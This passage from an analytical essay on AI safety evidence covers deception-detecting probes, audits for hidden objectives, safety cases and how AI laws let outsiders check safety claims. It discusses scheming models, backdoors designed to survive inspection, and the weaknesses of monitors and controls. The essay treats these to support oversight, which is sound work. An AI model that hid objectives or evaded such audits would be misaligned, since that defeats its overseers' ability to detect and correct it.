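which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would make practically no difference. Reducing the 1% doubt would, and so would evidence that the system can't be too bad even if the claim is wrong. Clean operation provides some of that evidence, but slowly.

### Looking inside the model

Inspection matters most for h, because a model that behaves perfectly in every test might still differ internally. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes of a model's internal activity separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

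That would make a useful monitor, but it is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective. The probes looked for deception in answers where the model was deceiving someone. If the office agent favours one supplier only in a situation that hasn't come up yet, there may be no deception for a probe to find. A probe can also miss kinds of deception its builders had no examples of. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that sends 10,000 honest emails a day would set off 100 false alarms a day.

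Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind exercise in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. Those with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the model's data. This is encouraging because the auditors had to find an objective they didn't already know about. But the teams differed in their access to data as well as in their tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The exercise also had only a few teams and one kind of planted objective, which is too little to estimate a detection rate reliably.

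If researchers had such a rate, they could use it in the same way as a test result. Suppose that an audit finds a hidden objective 75% of the time when there is one, and never reports one that isn't there. (Both figures are invented.) A clean audit would lower a 10% probability of a hidden objective to

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%.

No number of behavioural tests could do that for a model that hides perfectly. Four clean audits would bring the figure below 0.1%, but only if the auditors' mistakes were independent. Four teams using the same tools would probably all miss a well-hidden objective. A backdoor built to withstand inspection, like the ones Goldwasser and colleagues described, might escape all four audits.

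The tools have had mixed results. One popular method, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to break a model's activity into features that people can understand. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which it did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. They conclude that inspection is necessary for claims about hidden objectives but not yet sufficient, which seems right. For now, a clean inspection is a reason to lower h somewhat, while suspicious findings are a good reason not to release the model.

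### What AI safety cases leave out

A safety case is the natural place to put all this evidence, and AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the older field of safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases have lost much of what made the method useful. In most of them, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because it looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Safety engineers traditionally start a safety case before the design exists and continue it until the system goes out of use. For a language model, it would cover decisions such as what to leave out of the training data.

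They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. That argument should state the assumptions, such as that the testers got the best performance the model was capable of.

Lee and colleagues are more sympathetic to the newer approach. Traditional safety cases assume a fixed design and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may also be no correct answer to compare the model with, so a safety case may have to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. For the office agent, this would mean comparing its payment errors with those of the clerks who used to do the job. That comparison is practical and often what the company wants to know, but it wouldn't help with a danger that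 clerks never posed.

The most ambitious proposal is a high-assurance safety case, an auditable argument that a very capable AI system is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. There are good reasons to doubt that companies will produce one soon. They would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable state hackers and deal with scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own.

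Suppose a company had excellent evidence and had reduced the probability of scheming to 5%, but wanted the risk of catastrophe from scheming to be below 0.25%. Its controls would then have to stop at least 19 out of 20 scheming models from causing a catastrophe. Such controls might exist, but the company would struggle to prove that they work this well without a scheming model to test them on.

A company that can't make a safety argument for its system may carry on anyway. It would lose its place among the leading developers if it paused for long, and its managers may believe that less careful rivals would take over. These incentives apply to a company acting alone. A legal requirement on every developer would change them, at least within one country.

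### What laws accept as evidence

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 legal and policy instruments, 17 of them adopted or strengthened since 2019 by at least 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, were an OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' own voluntary frameworks. For each instrument, they asked how much access to a model an outsider would need to check its safety claims, and whether outside evaluators normally had that much access.

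They discuss seven of the instruments in detail. None gave a fully satisfactory answer:

| Instrument | Can outsiders check the claims? |
|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify | Partly, with ordinary tests |
| EU AI Act (Article 55), South Korea's AI Basic Act, India's AI guidelines, the Council of Europe convention, the OECD recommendation | Only in part, through special access arrangements |
| California's SB 53 | Not with the access evaluators normally have |

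Singapore did best because many of its claims break down into things testers can measure. The EU Act also contains vaguer demands. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but sets no standard for how accurate the interpretation must be. A coloured map of the words that most influenced an answer might meet this requirement, even if it showed little about how the model reached the answer.

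SB 53 replaced the vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have required outside parties to judge whether a model was safe. Seth and Sankarapu say the new law still addresses catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports. Anthropic writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that California and New York already require companies to test their models, summarise the results and publish a safety framework.

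These ratings measure whether outsiders could verify a claim, not whether a company is complying with the law, since a company can often comply using documents and its own tests. The ratings involve judgement. Seth and Sankarapu list the same kinds of accepted evidence for SB 53 and the EU Act but rate SB 53 lower, because they think verifying its claims about catastrophic risk would require looking inside the model. The ratings also depend on the access evaluators had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, which is changing. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

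Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry. They also want to extend voluntary access to include probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants some outside checks to be compulsory. In June 2026, he compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed regulating them through something like the US Federal Aviation Administration. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training.

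The strength of a safety argument depends on what evaluators may examine. Aviation regulators rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked an aircraft. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a finished model would have no comparable evidence, and could do little more than reduce the chance of ordinary mistakes. Evaluators inside a laboratory could also examine the training data, the model's internal activity and the software that limits what the model can do.
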